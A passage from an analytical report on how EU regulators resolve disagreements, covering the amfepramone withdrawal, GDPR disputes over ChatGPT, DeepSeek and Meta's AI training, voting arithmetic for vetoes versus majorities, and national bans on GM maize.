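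Artegodan won its case but received no damages. The case note *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market* (Salvatore, 2017) explains that an unlawful withdrawal does not by itself entitle the company to compensation. The British breach in *Synthon* was serious enough for liability, but in that case the law left the national agency almost no discretion.

### Amfepramone returns

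After the annulment, national authorities decided whether to allow the drug, and they did not all agree. By 2021, amfepramone was approved in Denmark, Germany and Romania. The Romanian agency asked for a review under Article 31, which began on 11 February 2021. This time there was new evidence, including studies of how patients in Germany and Denmark used the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Amfepramone-containing medicinal products* reports that patients were taking it for longer than three months, and that some had a history of heart disease or psychiatric illness. There was also evidence of use during pregnancy.

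PRAC recommended withdrawal in June 2022 and confirmed the recommendation on 27 October, after the companies asked for a re-examination. It had looked for further safeguards and found none that would work well enough. The coordination group agreed by majority on 10 November, and the Commission revoked the approvals on 13 January 2023, 23 months after the review began.

The strictest reading prevailed in 2000, lost in court in 2002 and prevailed again in 2023, almost 28 years after Germany first raised the matter. PRAC still considered the benefits limited, as the committee had in 1999. But new evidence on risk showed that the three-month limit, which had justified keeping the drug on sale in 1996, was not protecting patients.

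It is hard to say whether regulators could have learned this much sooner. The four dissenters' 1999 plan would have produced long-term data on efficacy and safety within a few years, but it would not necessarily have shown how doctors prescribed the drug outside a trial. The case of the starch infusions suggests a quicker way. Regulators let the product stay on sale but made the companies study whether hospitals obeyed the conditions, and in less than four years they had the evidence to reverse the decision.

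## What have data protection disputes over AI services shown?

The European Data Protection Board can force a national authority to change its decision, and it has several times made the Irish authority impose far larger fines than it had proposed. But none of the best-known disputes over AI services has led to a binding EU decision. Italy acted alone against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and a German authority that wanted to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts dropped its case within days.

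These disputes fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on information about identifiable people, which has applied since May 2018. It covers AI companies that train models on such information, so data protection authorities were disagreeing about AI before the AI Act existed. The GDPR's tests leave much to judgement. For example, a company may use people's data without their consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that those people's interests do not outweigh, and two authorities can easily weigh those interests differently.

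### The lead authority and the Board

Under the one-stop shop arrangement, a company established in the EU answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. Many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads many of the biggest cases.

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how the authorities cooperate. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to lodge a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must show how the draft puts people's rights at risk. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor.

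Under Article 65 of the GDPR, the Board decides by a two-thirds majority within one month, or two if the matter is complex. If it cannot reach that majority, a simple majority is enough. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision based on the Board's.

Under EU data protection law, unlike under the AI Act, authorities can object to a draft decision that clears a company as well as to one that punishes it. But only the lead authority can write the draft, and the others cannot object until it does.

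Article 66 lets an authority bypass the lead authority in exceptional circumstances and impose measures in its own territory for up to three months. The authority can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must take within two weeks by simple majority.

Most cases never reach the Board. The DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 163 of them by amicable settlement. When another authority objected to its draft decision on Microsoft's deletion of a user's files, the DPC revised the draft until every authority concerned accepted it. The authorities also agreed by consensus on the DPC's €530 million fine on TikTok for letting staff in China access European users' data.

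### Fines before and after the Board stepped in

The Board's decisions on Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, greatly increased the Irish fines.

| Case | Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information given to users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (January 2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook, transfers of data to the United States (May 2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

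Eight authorities objected to Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp. The Board found further breaches and told Ireland to consider the whole Meta group's turnover and every breach, not only the most serious, when setting the fine. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three, which shows that it can settle disputes about compliance deadlines too.

The legal question in the advertising case was whether Meta could show users personalised advertising without their consent by treating it as part of their contract. Ireland accepted in principle that it could. Ten authorities objected, and the Board rejected Meta's argument. Ireland fined Meta another €180 million over the same practice on Instagram.

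In the data transfers case, only four authorities objected to the lack of a fine, yet the Board sided with them. It told Ireland to start calculating the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. In a 2022 case about children's data on Instagram, the Board added a breach to Ireland's findings, and Ireland imposed a €405 million fine.

The Board's decisions against Meta favoured the more cautious authorities, unlike most arbitration over new medicines. This is partly because an objection normally has to show a risk to people's rights, so an authority that finds a draft decision too harsh has few grounds to object. The Meta cases therefore provide little evidence of how the Board would treat a lead authority that was too strict.

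### Two attempts at an urgent measure

In May 2021 the data protection commissioner in Hamburg, where Meta has its German office, used Article 66 to ban Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The ban covered Germany for three months, and Hamburg asked the Board to extend it to the whole EU. In July the Board found too little evidence to order final measures and asked Ireland's regulator to investigate.

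Norway, which takes part in the GDPR through the European Economic Area, succeeded two years later. After the Board's ruling on advertising, Meta changed its legal argument but kept showing most users personalised advertising without their consent. In July 2023 the Norwegian authority banned the practice in Norway for three months. On 27 October the Board ordered Ireland to ban it throughout the Area within two weeks.

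Unlike Hamburg in 2021, the Norwegian authority could rely on an earlier Board ruling on the legal question and on a recent Court of Justice judgment, in a German case against Meta, that interpreted the same provisions narrowly. A two-week urgent procedure is hardly long enough to settle a new interpretation, though it is long enough to enforce an existing one.

### What the EU courts decided

In its December 2022 decisions on advertising, the Board also told Ireland to investigate whether Meta was using sensitive data, such as information about health or political views. Ireland sued, arguing that the Board could not require it to look into additional issues. On 29 January 2025 the General Court dismissed the case. It held that an objection can concern the scope of an investigation, so the Board can make a lead authority widen its inquiry or start a new one.

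This power prevents a lead authority from avoiding a difficult question by leaving it out of the draft. But more than six and a half years passed between the complaints, which dated from May 2018, and the court's confirmation that Ireland had to examine the point.

Meta's own challenge, over WhatsApp, took longer still. The General Court refused to hear it in December 2022, reasoning that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could contest the Irish fine in the Irish courts. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling on 10 February 2026. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), the Board's decision directly concerned WhatsApp because it bound the national authorities and left them no discretion. The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the rules.

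The ruling gives companies a fairer hearing, because an Irish judge cannot annul a decision of the Board. It also means that two sets of courts can be considering the same fine at once. Meta had already tried to use this overlap to delay another case. It asked the Irish courts to pause an appeal until the EU courts had dealt with the WhatsApp case, but the Irish Court of Appeal refused in May 2025.

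### ChatGPT: a ban, a fine and an annulment

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority and each national authority could act for its own territory. The Italian authority, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, ten days after a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages.

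OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer notices, a way for users to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. No other EU authority banned ChatGPT, but several opened inquiries. In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to help the authorities share information, but the task force had no power to decide the case.

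In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the main grounds were that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for training and failed to inform users. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante's decision was the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI that any European authority had adopted.

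The court decided the case almost entirely on one procedural point, the trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported, and concluded that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI. It did not find that the company had complied with the GDPR. The reason Italy could not judge the case was almost certainly OpenAI's move to Ireland. In February 2024 an Irish subsidiary took over the service for European users, which made the DPC the lead authority nine months before the Garante adopted its fine. The Board had said in 2019 that the lead role can pass to another authority while a case is still open.

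A company needs to know which authority it answers to, which is a good reason for the lead role to move with the company. But if the first authority's work is lost, a company under investigation can gain by moving to another country. The Italian case would have ended better if the Garante had given its evidence to the Irish authority in early 2024 and then objected to any draft decision it found too lenient.

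OpenAI now takes its plans to the DPC before launch. In February 2025 it told the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as booking a table. The DPC asked for a technical demonstration and recommended clearer information for users, and OpenAI changed its notices before the EU launch in July. The Italian ban also led to changes within weeks. In both cases authorities improved the service without settling whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

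### DeepSeek: national measures without a lead authority

In January 2025 a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded apps in Europe. The Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

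Other authorities followed with milder measures. The Irish and French authorities sent DeepSeek questions, and the Dutch authority warned users. In February 2025 the Board widened the remit of its ChatGPT task force to cover other AI services. In June the Berlin commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because the company was sending users' data to China without adequate protection.

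The European Data Protection Board did not arbitrate over Italy's order against DeepSeek, and under Article 65 of the GDPR it could hardly have done so. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so there was no lead authority and no draft decision for others to contest. For the same reason, Italy did not need emergency powers, so their three-month limit did not apply to its order. Other countries had no duty to follow Italy or to explain why they disagreed. Under the AI Act's silence rule, they would have had to restrict the service too if nobody had objected to the ban.

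### Opinion 28/2024 and Meta's training data

The dispute over Meta's training data came closest to a formal clash between authorities. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The DPC raised concerns, and in June the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries asking for urgent measures. Meta paused the plan that month.

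In September the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Board for a formal opinion, seeking a common European position on AI training (*DPC statement on Meta AI*, 2025). Any authority can request such an opinion on a question that affects more than one country. If an authority later ignores the opinion, another authority or the European Commission can ask the Board for a binding decision.

The European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, about three months after it was asked for one, and answered three questions. The first was whether a trained model still contains personal data. The Board replied that authorities must check case by case, and that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. This was stricter than the view of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who had argued in July 2024 that large language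 models do not store personal data.

The European Data Protection Board accepted that a company can rely on a legitimate interest to train an AI model on personal data, but the company must show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Authorities should consider what people could reasonably expect when they posted the material, and whether safeguards such as an easy way to object reduce the harm.

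The third question concerned unlawfully trained models. The Board wrote that unlawful training can also make later use of a model unlawful, unless the developer has properly anonymised the model. A company that deploys another company's model should check how the developer trained it.

The opinion rejected the views that training always needs consent and that a finished model always falls outside the GDPR. It did not specify which safeguards would be enough for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Authorities could therefore disagree about Meta even if they agreed on every criterion, and they soon did disagree.

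Meta revised its plans, and the DPC sought the views of the other authorities and recommended changes. Meta sent users new notices, simplified the objection form, added filters to the data and set 27 May 2025 as the starting date. In April, the Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities warned users to object if they did not want Meta to use their posts (Euronews, 2025).

Hamburg went further in May and sent Meta a letter that could have opened an urgent procedure under Article 66. This could have led to a ban of up to three months on training with German users' data, according to *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* (Brandstätter, 2025). But on 23 May, a higher court in Cologne rejected a consumer group's request for an injunction against the training. Hamburg dropped the procedure on 27 May, in agreement with the other German authorities, because it did not consider it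 suitable for Germany to act alone. The aim was a consistent European approach, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order*.

Thomas Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, told Computer Weekly that he still thought the training should stop and that the European Court of Justice would eventually decide the question. The Cologne ruling was only preliminary, so a main case could still take the question to that court.

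No authority made a formal decision on Meta's plan. In its 2025 report, the DPC writes that it "has not approved or found compliant" the use of personal data for training. Yet outsiders took its conduct as clearance, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called it a "positive decision". Because the DPC issued no draft decision, Hamburg had nothing to object to under Article 60 and could not bring the dispute to the Board through Article 65. Hamburg's only direct route was an emergency measure, which is a poor way to settle a close question about how to weigh a company's interests against its users'.

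Waiting also had a consequence that a later ruling cannot undo. In its public notice *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the Hamburg commissioner's office (HmbBfDI) explained that current technology cannot remove the influence of training data from a model. A user who objects after training has started can prevent only future use. If the Court of Justice eventually agrees with Fuchs, its ruling could lead to damages or orders against the models, but the data will already have been used.

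### Commitments and a proposed change of law in 2026

Ireland handled LinkedIn's AI training plan in the same informal way. LinkedIn reduced the amount of data it would use and tightened its protection of minors before it started training in November 2025, and the DPC did not formally approve the plan. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to develop its Grok models, and it was still gathering information at the end of the year.

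In late 2026, the question moved from public posts to private messages. AI agents can read a user's email and chats if the user connects them, and several companies had planned to train models on what their agents found there. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that these companies had dropped the plans. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training "a serious intrusion" that breaks the GDPR. There is no public sign that another authority disagreed. This time the lead authority took a strict position itself and got a result within weeks, faster than any formal procedure could have. But the outcome depends on the companies' promises, and the DPC has not published the terms or the companies' names.

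Lawmakers may soon settle the wider question of AI training. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a text that would amend the GDPR for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it served an AI system, because the law would presume that the company has an overriding legitimate interest. noyb campaigns against the change, and the text does refer to people's existing right to object. The amendment still needs the European Parliament's agreement. If it became law, it would narrow the gap between Ireland and Hamburg by adopting something close to the more lenient reading.

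### Why the cases took so long

The Board's arbitration accounts for only a small part of the delay. Ireland opened the WhatsApp investigation in December 2018 and took two years to produce a draft. The authorities discussed it for another six months, and the Board then decided in about eight weeks. The court case that followed has lasted more than five years and has not yet reached the merits.

Investigations are slow partly because so many of them fall to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and received 16,160 new cases that year, 45% more than in 2024. It also reviewed 158 draft decisions from other countries. The companies it fines have the means to contest every step. TikTok, for example, obtained a court order in November 2025 that suspended the DPC's ban on its data transfers to China while it appeals.

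Differences in national procedure cause further delay. The law firm Matheson attributes much of the criticism of the one-stop shop to these differences and to slow handling of complaints. Other authorities also tended not to see a case in detail until the lead authority sent its draft decision, after it had fixed the scope of its investigation. As a result, the question of Meta's handling of sensitive data came up more than three years after the complaints.

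Regulation 2025/2518, which EU lawmakers adopted in late 2025, addresses these problems by setting common procedural rules and deadlines for cross-border cases. Under the political agreement of June 2025, as Mondaq summarised it, the lead authority has 12 months for simpler cases and 15 months for complex ones, and it can extend the limit for complex cases once by up to 12 months. It must also send the other authorities an early summary of the key issues, so that they can ask for a wider investigation before it drafts a decision.

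The extended limit of 27 months would not have changed the WhatsApp investigation much, since Ireland finished its draft in 24. It would have made more difference to the advertising complaints, which took 41 months to reach a draft. The regulation does not shorten court cases. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, but its rules apply only to investigations and complaints that start after 2 April 2027.

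The deadlines would also have done little in the AI disputes. The DPC reviewed Meta's training plan through supervision, not a formal inquiry, so a deadline would have helped only if one of the complaints had led to a case. DeepSeek would fall outside the regulation, as OpenAI would have in 2023, because processing is cross-border under the GDPR only if the company has an establishment in the EU.

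## Do national regulators drift toward the strictest reading?

National regulators show no general drift toward the strictest reading. Cautious authorities usually lost disputes over new medicines, but they won the main disputes over Meta's fines and eventually had the starch infusions suspended. Regulators face pressure to be both stricter and more lenient. The result depends largely on whether one authority can block a product for everyone or clear it for everyone. It also depends on how much a country loses by imposing a ban, as a long dispute over genetically modified maize suggests.

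### Pressures toward strictness

A company that sells in 27 countries may find it cheaper to build one version for the most demanding authority than to maintain several, and that authority's reading can then spread to other countries without a vote. The AI Act adds to this pressure, because a company that obeys one authority's order must correct its system throughout the EU. But software is easier to vary by country than a car or a machine, and a company can also leave the strict market. OpenAI left Italy for about four weeks in 2023, and drug companies often withdrew from strict markets before 2004. Leaving a small market costs little, so a strict reading in Germany will probably spread further than the same reading in Malta.

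Officials may also fear blame for visible harm more than blame for delay. If an approved product injures people, the victims are known and the approval can be traced to the official who signed it. People who would have benefited from a product that never arrived seldom know it. The argument is plausible, but people waiting for a product can also organise. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration created a faster approval route under intense pressure from HIV/AIDS patients and activists, who knew what they were waiting for. With a hiring tool, the harm from approving a bad product and the harm from delaying a good one are both hard to see, since applicants rarely learn why an employer rejected them. Fear of blame should therefore matter less for hiring tools than for AI that generates intimate images, where the victims can see the harm.

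A ban can also spread because neighbouring governments copy it. The first ban gives campaigners elsewhere a precedent to cite and other authorities a case file they can reuse. But governments don't always copy a ban. France acted alone over Diane-35, and no other EU authority followed Italy in banning ChatGPT.

### Pressures toward leniency

Companies can often choose which authority examines them first. In medicines they pick the reference state, and agencies compete for the fees. *Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation* (Abraham and Lewis, 1999) studied this competition soon after recognition became compulsory in 1998, drawing on 42 interviews with regulators and industry staff in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK. National agencies were under pressure to "sell themselves" as the fastest reviewers. At least half of the regulators worried that this competition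 and the harmonisation of safety standards threatened public health, and the Swedish regulators worried most. Most industry sources expected no harm.

Abraham and Lewis could not establish who was right because the procedures were secret. Their interviews show that regulators were anxious, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the assessments themselves would be. The financial motive was certainly real. *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion* reports that the British medicines agency, for example, drew its entire income from company fees.

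Competition for fees rewards speed, however, and a quick agency need not be lax. Companies also want assessments that other states will accept, so an agency whose reports kept failing in arbitration would lose customers. The later record does not settle the question. Dispute outcomes differed widely between reference states, but those differences cannot show whether companies had sought out lenient assessors.

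Under data protection law, a company can change its main regulator, as OpenAI did when it moved its European service to Ireland. The AI Act gives companies less choice, because the authority in each country can act on its own market. Where a system needs a certificate from a notified body, the provider still picks and pays the certifier, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. Companies may also have some choice of regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before sale. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that differences between national sandboxes could lead to "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies shop for the most convenient one. The gain would be limited, because authorities cannot relax the rules for participants and a company leaves the sandbox without a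 presumption of conformity.

### One authority deciding for everyone

Even if these pressures cancelled out, the rule for combining 27 judgments could produce very strict or very lenient results. Suppose 27 authorities examine an AI system that is in fact safe. Each is competent but has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it unsafe, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can block the system everywhere, it stays on sale only if all 27 get it right. The probability of a false block is therefore

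1 − 0.95^27 ≈ 0.75.

A safe system would have a 75% chance of being banned, even with unbiased authorities that are each right 95% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if each authority has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe system, and acceptance by any one of them opens the whole market, the chance that such a system is cleared is also 75%.

Majority voting nearly eliminates both errors, because at least 14 authorities would have to make the same mistake independently. The table shows how quickly the risk falls as more authorities are needed for a block.

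| Authorities needed to block the system | Chance of a false block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 14 (a majority) | Less than 1 in 100 billion |

Requiring well under half of the authorities to agree provides most of the protection against false blocks. Requiring more makes it harder to block a system whose danger is hard to find. If each authority has only a 30% chance of noticing a subtle fault in an unsafe system, at least one will almost certainly notice it, but a majority will only about 1.4% of the time. Majority voting works well only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, which may not be true of an authority that has not examined the system.

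*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of approving projects when everyone makes mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project needs the approval of two bureaus in turn, while in a "polyarchy" either of two firms can accept it. If each screener accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

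Suppose two screeners each independently approve 80% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. If both must approve, 64% of safe products and 1% of unsafe ones reach the market. If either can approve, 96% and 19% do. Neither rule is always better. When safe and unsafe products are equally common, letting either screener approve gives better results unless an unsafe product does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a safe one does good. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees and the level of consensus they should require.

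Letting any one authority veto a product is mathematically the same as requiring every authority to approve it. The working version of the first paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), includes this equivalence and shows how screeners should adapt to the rule. If one acceptance is enough, each screener should set a higher bar, because nobody will check an acceptance and others may already have rejected the project. If all must accept, each can set a lower bar. By the same logic, an authority should be more reluctant to impose an EU-wide ban than a national one. National officials have little reason to be, since they answer to their own public and the harm from a mistaken EU-wide ban falls mostly on other countries.

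*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the same problem among people who all want the common good. Each person estimates the value of an action with some random error, and anyone who thinks the value is positive can go ahead. The most optimistic person then decides for everyone, even if the average estimate is accurate. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, four people are enough for about an even chance that someone acts. The same problem occurs in reverse when one party can block, or "spoil", an action that others want, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. A national ban that applied across the EU would be spoiling, because the most pessimistic authority would decide for everyone.

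Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. They can allow for the unilateralist's curse in their own judgment by considering what it means that everyone else reached a different conclusion. Or they can defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote, even if they still disagree with it.

One objection is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved matters historically, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, goes further and argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. For product safety, the objection is strongest when the lone authority has found something the others have not seen, and much weaker when all the authorities have the same file and one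 judges it more harshly.

The AI Act falls between the two extremes. Under its silence rule, a national restriction spreads only if nobody objects within three months, so the other authorities can stop a mistake. Suppose each of the other 26 reads one notification in ten and has a 95% chance of recognising a wrong decision when it reads one. The chance that none of them objects to a mistaken ban is then about 7%. If each reads one notification in 50, the chance rises to about 61%. The spread of mistaken bans may therefore depend more on how many authorities have the staff to read notifications than on how strict any of them is. An objection only sends the case to the Commission, which can also make mistakes.

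### When authorities make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that authorities err independently, which they often do not. They may rely on the same flawed study, apply the same technical standard or consult the same few experts. Suppose that every mistaken finding comes from one shared study, which has a 5% chance of being misleading. All 27 authorities then err together or not at all, and the chance of a false block is 5% whether one authority can veto or a majority must agree. If half of each authority's errors come from the shared study and the other half are independent, a one-authority veto produces a false block about 52% of the time, and a majority vote about 2.5%.

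Bostrom and colleagues argue for voting but note that it reduces bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent. Adding authorities therefore gives little extra protection if they all read the same report. An authority that runs its own test adds more, even if the test is smaller.

The record of medicines suggests that national agencies' decisions are far from independent of one another. In the disputes that ended in approval, the median number of concerned states was eight. If eight states had each independently objected to 5% of files, about a third of procedures would have ended in dispute. Between 2006 and 2013, only 3.6% did, the share expected if each state had independently objected to about one file in 200.

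Several things could explain the gap. The serious-risk test excludes many objections, and agencies settle others before the formal stage. Concerned states also start from the reference state's assessment, so they tend to share its mistakes. Some agencies may not read every file closely. A low number of disputes is good news if it comes from better applications and clearer rules rather than inattention, but the totals don't show the cause.

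### Six scientific opinions against two maize bans

The clearest case of many governments becoming stricter concerns MON810, a maize from the American company Monsanto that contains a bacterial gene and produces its own insecticide. The Commission decided to authorise it in April 1998, after a committee of member states voted ten to one in favour, with four abstentions. France issued the formal consent that August, allowing companies to import, process and grow the maize throughout the Community.

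The law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) had a safeguard clause that let a state provisionally ban an authorised product if it had new evidence of a risk. Austria imposed a ban under this clause in June 1999. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the provisional prohibition* (2009), an EU scientific committee concluded in 2001 that Austria had supplied no new relevant evidence. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reached the same conclusion in July 2004, after Austria sent more material.

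The Commission then tried to make Austria lift the ban. A committee of member states reached no opinion, so the proposal went to the Council. National ministers could stop it there only with a qualified majority, then a little under three-quarters of the weighted votes. They did so on 24 June 2005, when they rejected all eight of the Commission's proposals to lift bans on GM crops in Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg. The environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, said the result "raises a host of questions", according to a Commission press release.

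The ministers justified the vote by saying there was still "a degree of uncertainty" about MON810 and asked for more evidence. EFSA looked again and in March 2006 found no reason to expect harm to health or the environment. In December 2006 the ministers rejected a second proposal on Austria, this time saying that risk assessments should take more account of regional differences in farming and ecology. Austria submitted new evidence on those differences, and in December 2008 EFSA again found nothing to justify the ban.

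Hungary, which banned the maize in January 2005, had a similar experience. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the provisional prohibition* (2009) on Hungary, a separate document with the same title, lists three EFSA opinions against the ban, from 2005, 2006 and 2008. In 2008, EFSA concluded that Hungary had not shown that its environment was different enough to need its own risk assessment. The ministers had already protected the ban in February 2007.

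The issue came back to the Council on 2 March 2009, when ministers rejected Commission proposals on MON810 maize in both countries and on T25 maize in Austria. DW's *Food Fight* (2009) reported that only Britain, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden supported the Commission. The campaign site GMWatch, in *Important cybereaction breakdown of GM ban vote*, counted 22 of the 27 states against the proposals. By then the EU's scientific advisers had issued six opinions on the Austrian and Hungarian bans, and none supported either ban.

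### Why voting did not correct the bans

In the 27-authority calculation, a majority vote corrects the mistakes of a single strict authority, but here the majority repeatedly protected the strict authorities against the scientific advice. One explanation is that the ministers were not voting on whether Austria's evidence was sound. A minister who wanted the freedom to ban crops at home had good reason to defend another country's ban, whatever EFSA had found. The Irish minister, for instance, told the Irish parliament that he had strongly supported both bans and was committed to a GM-free zone across Ireland (Oireachtas, 2009).

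The ministers may also have had a legitimate scientific concern. EFSA assessed the risks under existing rules, and in December 2008 the Council called for better assessment of long-term environmental effects. EU lawmakers later accepted that the rules needed updating on this point. Still, the ministers offered different scientific reasons in 2005 and 2006 and kept voting the same way after EFSA addressed them. This looks more like a disagreement about values, or about how much uncertainty to accept, than about the evidence.

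Figures in the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) show that opposition in votes on new crops also grew over time.

| Year | Crop for cultivation | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON810 maize | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2007 | Amflora potato | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 2009 | 1507 and Bt11 maize | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| 2014 | 1507 maize (informal vote) | 5 | 19 | 4 |

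The comparison is imperfect because the crops differed and the EU grew from 15 to 28 members, but the direction is clear. By 2015, nine states had banned MON810. Member states had also never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising any GMO since the 2003 regulation on GM food and feed took effect, so the Commission had to take every decision without their support. Such deadlock was rare in comparable EU committees, where only 82 of 1,946 votes in 2012 ended without an opinion.

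Governments were much less strict where bans were expensive. After the Council failed to reach a qualified majority either way in October 2007, the Commission ordered Austria to allow imports and processing of MON810. Austria complied within three weeks, in May 2008, but kept its ban on growing the crop. European livestock farmers relied heavily on imported soy, about 90% of it from countries that grew mainly GM varieties, and GM-free soymeal cost about €40 more per tonne under long-term contracts. In 2015 only one member state had safeguard measures against GM food or feed, although many voted against new authorisations. A ban on growing GM maize cost most countries very little, because few of their farmers wanted to plant it.

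Austria's ban applied only in Austria, whereas the silence rule would spread an AI ban to other countries. Farmers elsewhere kept planting the maize, and in 2013 they grew it on 148,660 hectares, 92% of them in Spain. That was only about 1.5% of the EU's maize area. Rules became stricter country by country, through government decisions and votes, rather than by one authority deciding for all.

### The 2015 opt-out

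In March 2015, the European Parliament and Council stopped treating every dispute over GM crops as a question of safety. Under their *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015), the EU still decides whether a GM crop is safe, but each member state can decide whether farmers may grow it there. The directive does not let states block imports or sales of the harvest.

One of the two ways a state can opt out is to ask for all or part of its territory to be excluded while the EU is considering an application. The state must ask within 45 days of the scientific assessment. The Commission passes the request to the company, which has 30 days to respond. If the company does not insist on its original application, the exclusion takes effect without the state having to give a reason.

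If the company insists, or if the EU has already authorised the crop, the state can adopt its own ban. It must base the ban on grounds other than the health and environmental risks that EFSA assesses, such as land use, agricultural policy, social and economic effects, or the difficulty of keeping GM and other crops apart. It must send the draft to the Commission 75 days before adopting it. The ban must be proportionate and not discriminate against foreign products.

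States had from 2 April to 3 October 2015 to request exclusion, without giving reasons, for crops that were already authorised, such as MON810 maize. Nineteen did so, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016), which put the exclusions into effect. Seventeen requested exclusion for their whole territory, while Belgium and Britain requested it only for certain regions, according to DW's *EU states request GMO opt-out* (2015). The trade publication AgroPages, in *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops*, listed eight countries that had not previously banned the maize, including Denmark and the Netherlands.

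The Dutch government voted in 2009 to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans, but in 2015 it excluded its own territory. Opting out was easy, since it required no evidence and no dispute with the company, and that is a simpler explanation for the change than governments copying one another. None of the five countries that grew the maize opted out, so the exclusions changed nothing in the fields. Once states could choose freely, they divided largely according to whether their farmers used the product, which is hard to reconcile with a steady drift toward the strictest reading.

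Companies seldom resisted. The German authority BVL reports in *National prohibitions* that applicants did not object when Germany asked to be excluded from all the pending applications, which were all for maize. A company probably had little to gain from contesting the exclusion of a country whose government and consumers opposed its product, particularly if the crop could still enter as animal feed.

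The Court of Justice has limited the older route, emergency bans, but upheld the opt-out. In 2013 Italy banned MON810 maize as an emergency measure, and the farmer Giorgio Fidenato planted it anyway. EUbusiness reported that in September 2017 the Court held that a state could not take such a measure on the precautionary principle alone, without evidence that the product was likely to pose a serious risk. Italy had meanwhile used the opt-out, and Fidenato challenged that too. On 5 February 2026 the Court upheld the opt-out procedure and the resulting Italian ban, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the *Fidenato* cases (2026). It held that a state needs no specific justification if the company does not object, and that free movement is intact because people can still import and buy products that contain the maize.

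In *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, Geraci sees the ruling as part of a move away from a science-centred model. That is true for the decision to grow a crop, but EFSA's role in deciding whether it is safe has not changed. The opt-out arguably protected that role, because a government that dislikes GM crops no longer has to claim that EFSA overlooked a danger.

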